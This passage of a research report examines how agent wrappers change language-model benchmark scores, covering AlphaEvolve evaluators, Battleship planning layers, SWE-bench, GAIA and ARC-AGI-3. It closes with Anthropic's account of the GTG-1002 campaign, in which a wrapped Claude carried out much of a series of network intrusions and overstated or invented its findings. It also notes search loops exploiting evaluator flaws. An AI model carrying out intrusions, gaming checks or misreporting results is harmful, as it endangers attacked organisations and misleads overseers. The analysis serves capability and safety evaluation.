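Test speed matters because the loop tests so many programs. With the 150 evaluators that FunSearch typically used and one minute per test, a million programs take under five days. If each test were a day-long laboratory experiment, the same number would take about 18 years. A loop that needed only 5,000 programs could finish in about 33 days, if a laboratory could automate the experiments and run 150 at once. The limit on test time therefore depends partly on how good the model's proposals are, and it may loosen as models improve.

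The score also has to distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt. Romera-Paredes and colleagues put theorem proving outside FunSearch's scope in 2023 because a proof normally either works or doesn't, so the search has no partial progress to build on. Repeated guessing with a plan verifier has a similar problem, since it helps only if the model is sometimes right.

The search will also favor programs that exploit any mistake in the evaluator. If the evaluator in the bin-packing example didn't check capacity, the highest-scoring rule would put every item in one bin. Sander guarded against this with a separate checker that allowed no overlap at all between circles, and Peng and colleagues hid most of the evaluator's output so that programs couldn't leak the test data. A score can also be misleading when the evaluator has no mistakes. When Pelleriti and colleagues rescored the contest programs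 on private tests, two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve had improved its public score but lost 1,610 rating points on the private tests.

Many real-world goals have no score like this. Nobody can quickly measure a medicine's effects over 20 years or replay a negotiation 5,000 times with small changes. A simulation could replace the real test, but the loop would optimise for the simulation, including its errors. A language model could do the scoring, but the loop would tend to select whatever that model overrates. AlphaEvolve can use a model's judgement for qualities that are hard to define, such as a program's simplicity, but it combines this with an evaluator that runs the code.

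Other goals are easy to score, such as making software faster or finding an input that crashes it. For these, most of the remaining work is writing the evaluator. Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent* describes a commercial version that includes the models, the program database and the prompt sampler, but leaves the customer to design the evaluator.

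## A Battleship agent with its planning layers added one by one

*How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do* (Jung and Son, 2026) adds layers to an agent for the game Battleship one at a time, whereas the AlphaEvolve ablations removed parts from a complete system. Only the last layer calls a language model. The agent won half its games just by tracking where the ships could be, and about three-quarters once it also simulated its next move. Letting a model revise the agent's strategy didn't help. A wrapper can therefore play this game well with no model at all, but the study is weak evidence about how much a model could add, because Jung and Son tried only a small one in a minor role.

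### The game and the four layers

Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025) introduced this version of the game, Collaborative Battleship, in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later*. Ships covering 14 cells lie hidden on an 8×8 board. To win, the player must sink every ship within 40 shots. The player can also ask up to 15 yes-or-no questions of a partner who sees the whole board. Jung and Son set the noise so that about 10% of observations are wrong.

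Their four layers are:

1. Belief tracking. The program keeps 500 sample boards that fit what it has observed. If 300 of them have a ship on a cell, it puts the chance of a hit there at 60%. It always shoots at the likeliest cell and never asks a question.
2. Planning. The program simulates each candidate shot or question one step ahead and favours those that should narrow down the possible boards most. It reserves some questions for finding ships early on and some for finishing them off later.
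3. Rule-based reflection. The program tracks how well its predictions turn out. If they stay poor for at least two turns, and a simulation suggests that a change would help, it switches to a strategy that the researchers wrote in advance.
4. Revision by a model. Under the same conditions, a language model can write the change instead.

### Simulating one step ahead

Suppose the only ship left is three cells long and lies in a row of six open cells. It can start at cell 1, 2, 3 or 4, and all four positions are equally likely. The ship covers cell 3 in three of the four, so the belief-tracking program shoots there, with a 75% chance of a hit.

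Simulating a shot shows how many ship positions each result would leave. A hit on cell 3 leaves three positions and a miss leaves one, for an average of 2.5. A shot at cell 2 has only a 50% chance of hitting, but it leaves two positions either way. A program designed to narrow down the positions therefore shoots at cell 2.

That is the wrong shot for this ship. If the program then always fires at the likeliest cell, it averages one miss before sinking the ship, compared with 0.75 if it starts with cell 3. The program can also ask whether the ship covers cell 2, which gives the same information without using a shot and cuts the average to 0.5 misses.

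A noisy answer is less useful but still worth having. If the answer is 90% reliable, a "yes" gives a 95% chance of hitting cell 3, and a "no" gives a 95% chance of hitting cell 4. Grand and colleagues' program asks a question when the expected hit chance after the answer, multiplied by 0.95 to favour acting sooner, is higher than the best hit chance now. Here the two values are about 90% and 75%, so it would ask.

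### Results over 54 games

Jung and Son ran each system three times on each of 18 boards. The models playing alone had no belief tracker or decision rules and chose every move themselves.

| System | Turns with a model call | Questions per game | Win rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief tracking | 0% | 0 | 50.0% | 37.1–62.9% |
| With planning | 0% | 11.9 | 74.1% | 61.1–83.9% |
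| With reflection installed but off | 0% | 8.0 | 57.4% | 44.2–69.7% |
| With reflection on | 0% | 8.0 | 55.6% | 42.4–68.0% |
| With model revision | 4.3% | 8.9 | 53.7% | 40.6–66.3% |
| Llama-4-Scout alone | 100% | 14.8 | 0% | 0–6.6% |
| gpt-5-nano alone | 100% | 12.4 | 29.6% | 19.1–42.8% |
| gpt-5-mini alone | 100% | 14.2 | 77.8% | 65.1–86.8% |

The intervals for belief tracking and planning overlap between 61.1% and 62.9%, although Jung and Son say they don't. The mistake doesn't overturn the result. *Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, a paper on health surveys, explains that two 95% intervals can overlap even when a formal test finds a significant difference. The win rates correspond to 27 and 40 wins out of 54 games, and standard tests on those counts give p-values between 0.01 and 0.02. These are only a rough guide, since games on the same board aren't independent, but planning probably did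 help.

The improvement may look bigger than it was because many games were close. Jung and Son also report F1, a score that combines the share of shots that hit with the share of ship cells found. Planning raised it only from 0.522 to 0.539. Winning with the 40th shot gives an F1 of 0.519, and running out of shots with one cell left gives 0.481, so a slightly better player can win many more games.

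### Questions, planning and belief

Adding the planning layer changed two things at once: the agent chose actions by simulation, and it asked roughly 12 questions per game, where the belief tracker asked none. Jung and Son argue that the benefit doesn't come only from asking more questions, because the simulation selects and times each one. They may be right, but they didn't run the obvious control, a belief tracker that asks 12 randomly chosen questions.

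The next layer suggests that the rules for asking matter a good deal. When Jung and Son installed reflection but left it switched off, the agent won nine fewer games. Reflection can't have caused that. The new version also had different rules for asking questions and asked only eight per game, which Jung and Son acknowledge as a confound. (A drop of nine games could also be chance, with a p-value of about 0.07.)

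The paper credits planning with the "heavy lifting" because planning raised the win rate more than any other layer it measured. But it had no baseline for measuring the gain from belief tracking. A player who shot at random, without repeating a cell, would sink every ship within 40 shots in about one of every 2,000 games. Compared with that, belief tracking raised the win rate from almost zero to 50%, about twice the gain from planning. The wrapper still produced the improvement, but more of it came from tracking probabilities than from looking ahead.

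The belief tracker may also have been a weak baseline. Grand and colleagues tested a similar program that always shot at the cell most likely to contain a ship and asked no questions. It found 98.9% of ship cells on average, so it must have sunk every ship in at least 84% of games. The boards were different, and Jung and Son describe shot results as noisy too, so their game may have been harder. Still, planning would have had less room to improve on a stronger baseline.

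### What the model had left to do

The complete four-layer system won 29 games, two more than belief tracking and 11 fewer than planning without the later layers. Jung and Son conclude that the model's role in this setting is small and occasional. They tested this with Gemma 4 E4B, a small model that ran locally, and didn't try gpt-5-mini in the same role. Gemma 3n, a related small model, won none of its 54 games when it played alone, so it isn't surprising that a model of this kind made a poor adviser.

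The 4.3% figure also measures how often the researchers' rules allowed a call, not how often a good model could have improved the move. The result was unstable too. The version with model revision won 61.1% of the first 18 games, compared with 50.0% without it, but did slightly worse over all 54 games.

Rule-based reflection had almost no overall effect, but Jung and Son argue that it helped on some boards and hurt on others, and that it only needs better calibration. On board 17, for example, it raised the average F1 by 0.092. In one of the board's three games, which they describe, F1 rose from 0.333 to 0.609, and that gain alone is enough to produce the whole average increase. With so few games per board, differences of this size could easily be luck.

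The strongest evidence against a small role for models is gpt-5-mini, which won 42 games on its own, two more than the best wrapper. It worked out its own beliefs and plans in its chain of thought, so a good enough model doesn't need a planning wrapper for this game, although the wrapper is far cheaper because it makes no model calls. The wrapper also relied heavily on people, who specified how it would generate possible boards, what questions it could ask and when it would change strategy. Jung and Son accept that Battleship suits this approach unusually well.

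### The original study kept the model in the loop

Grand and colleagues had already added layers to a similar agent, but their model always wrote the questions. One layer had the model suggest up to ten questions and picked the most informative. Another used a set of sample boards to choose each shot, and a third used one-step lookahead to decide whether to ask or shoot. The table gives F1 scores because their win rates come from head-to-head comparisons of players and aren't comparable to Jung and Son's.

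| Layers | Llama-4-Scout | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.367 | 0.450 | 0.716 |
| Best of several questions | 0.393 | 0.471 | 0.698 |
| Belief-based shots | 0.685 | 0.727 | 0.708 |
| Both | 0.741 | 0.753 | 0.722 |
| Both, with lookahead | 0.764 | 0.782 | not tested |

For the two weaker models, belief-based shots helped by far the most, and lookahead added less than 0.03. GPT-5 gained almost nothing from the wrapper, perhaps because its own reasoning already did something similar.

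The weaker models still helped. The program that asked nothing scored 0.614 on these boards, while belief-based shots with Llama's questions scored 0.685. Jung and Son's best score was 0.557, and they suggest that their agent may have scored lower because it could ask only about regions of the board. A model can generate more varied questions, but a program generated the questions in their agent, so their experiment couldn't measure what a model would have added.

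These scores also show that a layer's contribution depends on what else is present. Better questions added 0.026 to Llama's score when it chose its own shots, but 0.056 when a program chose them, probably because Llama couldn't make good use of the extra information. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, handles this by averaging a part's contribution over every order in which the parts could be added. With two parts there are only two orders:

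- Better questions: (0.026 + 0.056) / 2 = 0.041
- Belief-based shots: (0.318 + 0.348) / 2 = 0.333

Together these make up the full gain of 0.374.

### Adding and removing parts of other agents

Comparing complete wrappers can show which one works best, but not which of its parts is responsible. Removing one part at a time is better, but it can mislead when parts overlap. If two checks catch the same mistakes, removing either one changes nothing, so both look useless.

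Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, avoided this problem by testing all 32 combinations of five components: tools, memory, and instructions to plan, reason step by step and reflect. On school-level maths problems, a small Llama model scored 43% with tools, reasoning and reflection, compared with 22% with tools alone and 24% with all five components. Testing only the last two setups would have missed most of this gain. Adding the planning instruction lowered the score on average, both here and on a test of factual questions. This instruction only told the model to break the task into smaller goals, so the result isn't evidence against search.

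The effects also varied by model. On the factual questions, adding reflection to tools lowered the small model's score from 0.284 to 0.212 but raised a much larger Llama model's score from 0.369 to 0.441, though Liu ran the larger model only once. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the main combinations hardly differed. Each new component doubles the number of runs needed to test every combination, so ten components would need 1,024 runs.

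In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the control loop fixed and varied three parts of the wrapper. The planning part was a task list that the model wrote and updated as it worked. With weaker models, the list kept the agent going long enough to attempt an edit, which raised both the success rate and the cost. With stronger models, it mostly saved money by cutting out repeated checks after an edit.

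Anthropic describes a less formal version of the method. An engineer built a wrapper in which one agent planned an application, another wrote it and a third tested it. He first removed many parts at once, but the results got worse and he couldn't tell which parts had mattered, so he began removing them one at a time. With Claude Opus 4.6, he no longer needed to split the work into short stages. The planner still helped, because without it the model built less ambitious applications. The tester was worth using only on tasks near the limit of what the model could do alone. He judged most of this by inspecting the applications, which is much weaker evidence than a count of games won. Still, removing parts one at a time is a practical way to find out which ones a new model has made unnecessary.

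Measuring planning layers one by one requires an agent whose parts can be separated. In many agents, a single prompt tells the model to keep track of the situation, choose an action, look for mistakes and repair them. Jung and Son point out that removing one of these jobs from the prompt also changes how the model does the others, because it produces them all in the same text. The model can also keep doing a job after its instruction is deleted. Fan and colleagues say they measured the effect of the task list, not of planning in general, because a model without the list can still plan in its chain of thought. To measure a job separately, a researcher would have to move it into code or a separate model call, and the result would then apply to the rebuilt agent, which may not behave like the original.

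## The same model scored in different wrappers

Most wrappers are harder to separate into parts than the Battleship agent, so researchers usually compare complete ones. They give one model the same tasks in two or more wrappers and compare the scores, which can differ by less than one percentage point or by more than 30. On the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 37 points higher in a wrapper that preserved more of its earlier work. A score from a single wrapper is therefore a poor guide to the most a model can do. It is much harder to tell from these comparisons how much planning a wrapper supplies, because the wrappers differ mainly in tools, memory and instructions.

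### Claude models on SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench asks an agent to fix a reported problem in a real software project, then runs the tests that came with the original fix. SWE-bench Verified is a subset that people screened for unclear tasks and unfair tests. A common baseline is mini-SWE-agent, a wrapper of about 100 lines that lets the model run commands and does little else. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, compared leaderboard scores for three older Claude models in this wrapper and in more elaborate ones:

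| Wrapper | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 4 Sonnet | Claude 4 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 52.8% | 64.9% | 67.6% |
| SWE-agent | 62.4% | 69.0% | – |
| Listed as "Tools" | 63.2% | 72.4% | 73.2% |
| OpenHands | 66.4% | 70.4% | – |

OpenHands added 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 5.5 with Claude 4 Sonnet. Part of the decline is because the newer model failed fewer tasks to begin with, but OpenHands also removed a smaller share of those failures, 16% compared with 29%. The share removed by the "Tools" wrapper fell less, from 22% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 21% with Claude 4 Sonnet and 17% with Claude 4 Opus.

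The gap is even larger for an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites work by Pimpale and colleagues in which the model scored 33% with little effort to draw out its abilities and 62.2% with a lot of effort.

Leaderboard entries are not a controlled experiment, because different teams submit them and may allow different amounts of computation. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) also summarises well-known flaws in SWE-bench itself. Some issue reports contain the solution, and some tests are so weak that wrong fixes pass. The project files once contained later changes, including the correct fix. Models may also have memorised popular projects, and the best systems now score too high for the benchmark to separate them.

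These flaws can exaggerate or understate the difference between wrappers. A wrapper that makes it easier to look through a project's history could score higher because the model finds the answer there. If the model has memorised the fix, it can succeed in almost any wrapper.

### Three open models on SWE-Bench Pro V2

Dan and colleagues tried to remove such problems from SWE-Bench Pro, a successor with longer tasks. They repaired 391 of its 731 public tasks, discarded 89 and cut the agents off from the internet. They then ran three open-weight models, each at its highest reasoning setting, on the remaining 642 tasks in three wrappers. One wrapper, mini-SWE-agent, offers a single command-line tool and stops any command after 30 seconds. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, add separate tools for reading, searching and editing files and have no such time limit.

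| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

Dan and colleagues calculate that the wrapper explained 0.3% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, while the model explained 2.7% and the task 32%. The wrapper figure depends heavily on how it is calculated, so it doesn't prove that wrappers don't matter.

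Averaged over the three models, success rates with the three wrappers were 94.3%, 92.2% and 95.2%. The variance of these rates (their average squared distance from the mean) is about 0.00016. Individual runs either succeed or fail, so with an overall success rate of 93.9%, their variance is 0.939 × 0.061, or about 0.057. The variance between wrappers is therefore about 0.3% of the variance between runs. The same calculation for the models gives about 2.6%.

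Even a very large wrapper effect would look small on this measure. If the model solved 40% of tasks in one wrapper and 60% in another, the choice of wrapper would explain only 4% of the variance, because the outcome of a single run would still be hard to predict from the wrapper alone.

The ratio between the model's share and the wrapper's is more informative, but it depends on Inkling. Without Inkling, the model would explain only about twice as much as the wrapper, and both shares would be close to zero. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 scored at least 95.6% in every wrapper, so they had almost no room to improve. Inkling had more room, and its score varied by 7.5 points between wrappers. On the 51 hardest tasks, it solved 32 with OpenCode and 21 with Pi.

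The wrapper had a bigger effect on token use, at least for one model. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent. GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in each of the three wrappers.

### A 28-point difference on GAIA

GAIA is a set of questions for a general assistant, which take web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace gave 139 of them to five models, with three attempts at each question, in three wrappers:

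- **ReAct:** the model alternates between deciding what to do and doing it, in a single loop.
- **Planner-Actor-Rater:** one call divides up the task, another carries out the parts with tools, and a third reviews progress and can ask for revisions.
- **Planner-then-executor:** the model writes a plan without using any tools, and a fresh call then follows it.

Anthropic's service sometimes returned an error code that its own software couldn't read, which crashed many of the Claude runs in the two structured wrappers. The table shows the gap between each model's best and worst wrapper on the harder questions, in percentage points, both with the crashed runs counted as wrong and with them left out.

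| Model | Crashed runs counted as wrong | Crashed runs left out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 6 |

Opus 4.7 had the largest gap once Starace left out the crashed runs, scoring 56% with ReAct and 84% with Planner-Actor-Rater. Counting the crashes as wrong is unfair to the structured wrappers, but leaving them out may inflate those wrappers' scores. The faulty code came from a tool for fetching web pages, and questions that need many pages may be harder than average. The true gap for Opus is probably between 14 and 28 points.

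The ReAct wrapper also had different tools. It had a web browser that the model had to operate page by page, while the other two had a web search tool and a text editor. Starace acknowledges that any comparison with ReAct therefore mixes the effect of the loop with the effect of the tools.

The two structured wrappers had identical tools, so the comparison between them is cleaner, but neither was consistently better. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 86.0% of the harder questions right with planner-then-executor and 75.2% with Planner-Actor-Rater. On the easier questions, Haiku 4.5 scored only 22.6% with planner-then-executor, much worse than with either of the other wrappers. Writing the whole plan in advance may help a strong model and hurt a weak one, though two cases are little evidence for that.

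Extra computation doesn't explain the structured wrappers' advantage. On the harder questions, ReAct averaged 22 tool calls and about 4,800 output tokens per attempt, while the two structured wrappers averaged 6 to 9 calls and about 3,000 tokens. But reasoning was off for every model. Starace had planned to turn it on, but found in pilot runs that the cost was hard to predict. When a wrapper tells a model without reasoning to write a plan, the model does some of the work it would otherwise do in its chain of thought, so the gaps might have been smaller with reasoning on.

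### Price and performance on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard records the accuracy and cost of agents on several benchmarks. In a 2026 analysis, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues used its results for 18 models, most of which had run both in a general-purpose wrapper and in one designed for a particular benchmark. In the general-purpose wrapper, the model does everything, including searching the web, by writing Python code.

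At the same accuracy, the best specialist wrappers cost about a hundredth as much as the general one. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the price of a given level of performance about tenfold each year, so in the strongest cases switching wrappers could lower the price as much as two years of algorithmic progress. Most specialist wrappers raised accuracy on average, but some did so by using many more tokens.

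They also tested whether the wrapper or the language model explained more of the variation in accuracy. They started with a statistical model that predicted accuracy from price and benchmark, then added the identity of either the language model or the wrapper. Adding the wrapper improved the predictions more.

Including price first in this analysis probably reduces the credit given to stronger models, which usually cost more per token. Most of the specialist wrappers also ran on only one benchmark, so it is hard to tell a good wrapper from an easy set of tasks. Gundlach and colleagues added the variables in stages to limit this problem. They also warn that every result is relative to one general-purpose wrapper, and a worse baseline would have made all the specialists look better.

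Changing the wrapper substantially changed the ranking of the models on most of the benchmarks. But Starace cites a study by Ndzomga, with 33 wrappers and over 70 model configurations, in which the ranking stayed stable even though scores were hard to predict in a new wrapper.

### Why the studies disagree

Two further studies found small effects. In *BankerToolBench*, Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026) had agents produce the spreadsheets and presentations that junior investment bankers prepare. Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 52.9 and 53.2 out of 100 in three open-source wrappers, and GPT-5.2 between 54.5 and 56.7. Both models scored far below the maximum, so a ceiling effect can't explain why the wrappers made so little difference.

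In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 25,000 runs on scientific tasks. The model's reasoning ability, which they estimated from separate test questions, accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, and the wrapper for 1.5%. Both percentages leave out the variation that the analysis could not explain. If the wrapper's share in SWE-Bench Pro V2 were calculated the same way, it would rise from 0.3% to about 0.8%.

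Both studies compared similar wrappers. Lau and colleagues tested three mature agents that can all run code and edit files, and Ríos-García and colleagues tested two simple loops with the same standardised tools. But the models in the second study ranged from GPT-4o to the much newer Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the wrappers are similar and the models are very different, the model will look more important. The comparisons that found big wrapper effects used much more varied wrappers, such as a bare command line against a full product, or a general agent against one built for the test.

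The size of the wrapper effect also depends on how it is measured. A maximum gap, such as Starace's 28 points, reflects only the most sensitive model, while a share of variance averages over all of them. Wrappers that produce equally good work can also differ greatly in the resources they use. In the banking tasks, GPT-5.2 took an average of 16 minutes per task in OpenCode and 30 in OpenHands, and scored 56.1 and 54.5 respectively. Gundlach and colleagues would count that difference in time as a substantial wrapper effect, but a leaderboard that lists only scores would show almost none.

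### Whether the gains shrink as models improve

The SWE-bench Verified scores suggest that better models depend less on the wrapper. Hu and colleagues tested this under controlled conditions with ten open-weight models from two families, all with reasoning off. They compared mini-SWE-agent with OpenCode on 300 tasks from the original SWE-Bench Pro. Among the Qwen models, OpenCode's advantage fell from about six points for the weakest model to 2.7 for the strongest.

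The DeepSeek family didn't follow this trend. OpenCode hardly helped the weakest model, helped the middle ones most, and made almost no difference to the strongest, whose two scores were 34.3% and 33.7%. A model may have to be fairly capable before it can use a complicated wrapper, and a still more capable model may not need one.

The pattern reversed on two less familiar kinds of task. In ProgramBench, the model studies how a finished program behaves and then rebuilds the whole program, which can take tens of thousands of lines of code. Only the newest models consistently did better on it in OpenCode. On the full benchmark, OpenCode raised Qwen3.7-Max's score from 42.9 to 51.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 45.1 to 52.5. GitTaskBench, a set of open-ended jobs that use existing software projects, gave a similar result.

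Hu and colleagues suggest that bug fixing follows a fairly fixed routine, and that developers may have trained recent models on such tasks. A model that has learned the routine doesn't need a wrapper to impose it. Writing a large program from scratch has no such routine, so a strong model still gains from better tools and organisation.

Starace found a similar split on GAIA. With crashed runs left out, the gap between wrappers on the easier questions fell as models got stronger, from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, the gap was 26, 22 and 28 points. Wrapper gains seem to disappear on tasks a model has mastered but stay about the same size on harder ones. A wrapper that no longer helps a model fix bugs may therefore still help it with more difficult work.

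### GPT-6 Astra in two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 puts an agent into simple turn-based games with no instructions, so it has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, every leading model scored below 1% when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, while people with no preparation had solved every game.

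Each level's score is the human's number of actions divided by the AI's, squared and capped at 100%, and later levels count for more. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. If that player needed 10 actions and the AI needed 20, the AI gets 25%. If the AI needed 100, it gets 1%. Reasoning does not lower the score, but forgetting a rule can lower it a lot, because the agent wastes actions rediscovering it.

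ARC Prize runs models in two wrappers. According to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward notes chosen by the model. The Provider Adapter uses features of the developer's own service to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to replace old material in long conversations with a shorter version that the model can build on.

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a similar jump that OpenAI had reported for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

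| Model | Wrapper that keeps little | Wrapper that keeps reasoning and compacts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own run) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The newer model gained slightly more from the wrapper, 37 points compared with 31. Changing the model raised the score more, by 55 points in one column and 62 in the other. These comparisons are approximate because ARC Prize did not run Sol in the Provider Adapter. The title of OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) also implies that Sol started above 7.8%. Some news reports compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which credits the model with the points the second wrapper added.

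### Memory or search

As described, the Provider Adapter only changes what earlier information is still available to the model when it chooses its next action. It doesn't search, since it doesn't suggest moves, score positions or return the game to an earlier state. The immediate cause of the gain must therefore be memory.

The costs support this. A wrapper that won by searching more would normally cost more to run, but the run in the Provider Adapter cost about $19,000 and the one in the Standard harness about $26,000. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that, on the cases Astra solved in both wrappers, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times as fast. In the Standard harness, the model apparently spent much of its effort redoing work it had already done.

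Astra also scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points higher than in the Standard harness at maximum reasoning. There was little hidden reasoning to preserve at that setting, so most of the gain probably came from having a usable record of the game. But the two wrappers differ in both features, so the scores can't fully separate their effects.

Better memory can still make a model a better planner, because remembering what was tried is one of the five jobs in a planning task. ARC Prize observed Astra turning unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules, written in its own shorthand. On 96% of levels, Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester. So the model set up the problem, proposed moves, judged them and chose among them, and the wrapper helped it keep the results.

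Some wrappers, however, contain knowledge of the game. In tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game in a hand-built wrapper, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. The people who built the wrapper had evidently worked out much of the first game themselves. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts general settings that any customer can use and that nobody developed for this test, but rejects wrappers that encode knowledge of the benchmark.

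Strands Agents, which makes an open-source toolkit for agents, claims 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 in its own wrapper, compared with an official score of 30.16%. This is a vendor's figure for its own product, so it deserves much less weight than the scores ARC Prize measured. If the result can be repeated on games the developers had never seen, Opus 5 was also limited mainly by its wrapper in the official test.

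Later results are consistent with this. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, an article on a small news site, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% by December 2026, again with a provider adapter. The winner of a separate contest for ARC-AGI-3 scored 72.56% with a system that runs offline. On ARC-AGI-2, the previous version of the test, which uses static puzzles instead of games, the best contest score rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year. Contest entries are complete purpose-built systems, so the scores alone don't show how much of the rise came from better models and how much from the programs around them.

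### Planning, tools, memory and formatting

Hu and colleagues give the most direct evidence on which parts of an ordinary wrapper matter. They started with mini-SWE-agent and added one part at a time, testing on all 200 ProgramBench tasks. They turned reasoning off, which should have left plenty of room for a planning aid to help.

| Addition | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for reading, writing, editing and finding files | +4.6 | +3.5 |
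| Subagents designed for this benchmark | +5.9 | +4.5 |
| A task list that the model keeps up to date | small gain | small gain |
| Compressing the history | −4.9 | −3.9 |
| Everything together | +7.4 | +6.2 |

The part labelled "planning" was among the least useful, but a task list is only one way to plan. The specialised subagents changed how the agent spent its effort, which is closer to planning. When rebuilding jq, a data-processing program, the agent in the basic wrapper ran the original 133 times to see what it did, used up its budget and passed 25% of the tests. In the full wrapper, it ran the original 43 times and passed 68%. In another task, it started writing after only three trials in the basic wrapper, but made 45 trials in the full one. The researchers had designed separate subagents to study the original program, compare the copy with it and check the final submission, so they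 had worked out in advance what a good approach to this benchmark would be.

Compression lowered scores on ProgramBench, although compaction was part of the wrapper that did so well on ARC-AGI-3. A ProgramBench agent has to track many exact details, and a summary can lose one it needs, whereas the rules of a small game fit into a few lines. A wrapper's memory therefore has to suit the task, and a capable model can score low because of a bad summary.

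Some differences come from the software setup rather than from planning or memory. In SWE-Bench Pro V2, two of the wrappers gave the agent a version of Node, a program that runs JavaScript, that didn't match the one used for grading. In 13 runs, the agent rebuilt a component with the wrong version and the grading program crashed, so a run could fail even if the agent had planned well.

Few of these studies test search itself. The wrappers in the GAIA, banking and SWE-Bench Pro V2 experiments each follow a single line of work, perhaps with revisions, and don't keep alternatives to return to. LATS does, by searching a tree of possible actions. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Davidson and colleagues that LATS improved results about as much as a tenfold increase in training computation. Models were much weaker then, so the estimate may not apply to current ones.

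A wrapper can also raise a score by leaving the model less to work out. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had strong models write wrappers for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini, to use on questions about what characters in a story know, believe or want. The builder models could study 195 example questions with answers, but not the 3,900-question test. The best wrapper raised GPT-5.4-mini's average accuracy from 49% to 91%. Most of the improvement came from ordinary code that did part of the reasoning, from sorting questions by type and from enforcing the answer format. Encouraging the model to reason for longer contributed much less. On one of the four sets of questions, the builders found rules that could produce the answers almost mechanically. Every builder model tried produced some improvement, so a person no longer has to supply the knowledge in a wrapper.

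## Cyber operations run by agents, and what safety evaluations assume about wrappers

A wrapper that moves a score by 30 points makes models harder to rank on a leaderboard, but in a test of breaking into computer networks it can change whether people consider a model dangerous. In 2025, attackers put a model in a wrapper and used it to run large parts of real intrusions. Since then, models have completed long simulated attacks in fairly simple wrappers, so the argument that a model is safe for now because it cannot plan no longer applies to the strongest ones. It may still hold for weaker models, but a model's failure on a test supports it only if the testers also allow for better wrappers that somebody may write later.

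### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and describes as Chinese state-sponsored. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

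The attackers' wrapper connected Claude to standard security-testing tools, most of them open source. Claude split each attack into smaller tasks, and other copies of Claude carried them out. The wrapper tracked each attack's progress, moved it from one phase to the next and combined results from many sessions. It also used the results of one call to write the next request. Anthropic attributes this coordination to the framework's "orchestration logic", but it also calls Claude itself the orchestration system, so the boundary between model and wrapper is unclear.

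People made the decisions at a few fixed points:

| Stage | What people did | What Claude and the wrapper did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Named them | Very little |
| Surveying the network | Gave general direction | Nearly all the work |
| Starting the active attack | Read the findings and approved it | Found weaknesses and wrote up the findings |
| Using stolen credentials | Authorised it | Worked out what access they gave |
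| Taking data | Approved the final selection | Sorted the data by intelligence value |
| Keeping records | Nothing | All the work |

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, but share of effort is a poor measure of who planned the campaign. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes, so the person's share of the time was between 1% and 14%. But in those minutes the person decided whether the attack would go ahead. Within each phase, Claude seems to have chosen most of the steps itself.

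Claude was weakest at judging its own results. It often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It claimed to have credentials that did not work, and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The attackers therefore had to check its claims, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Models newer than those of September 2025 may make fewer such mistakes.

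### Doubts about Anthropic's account

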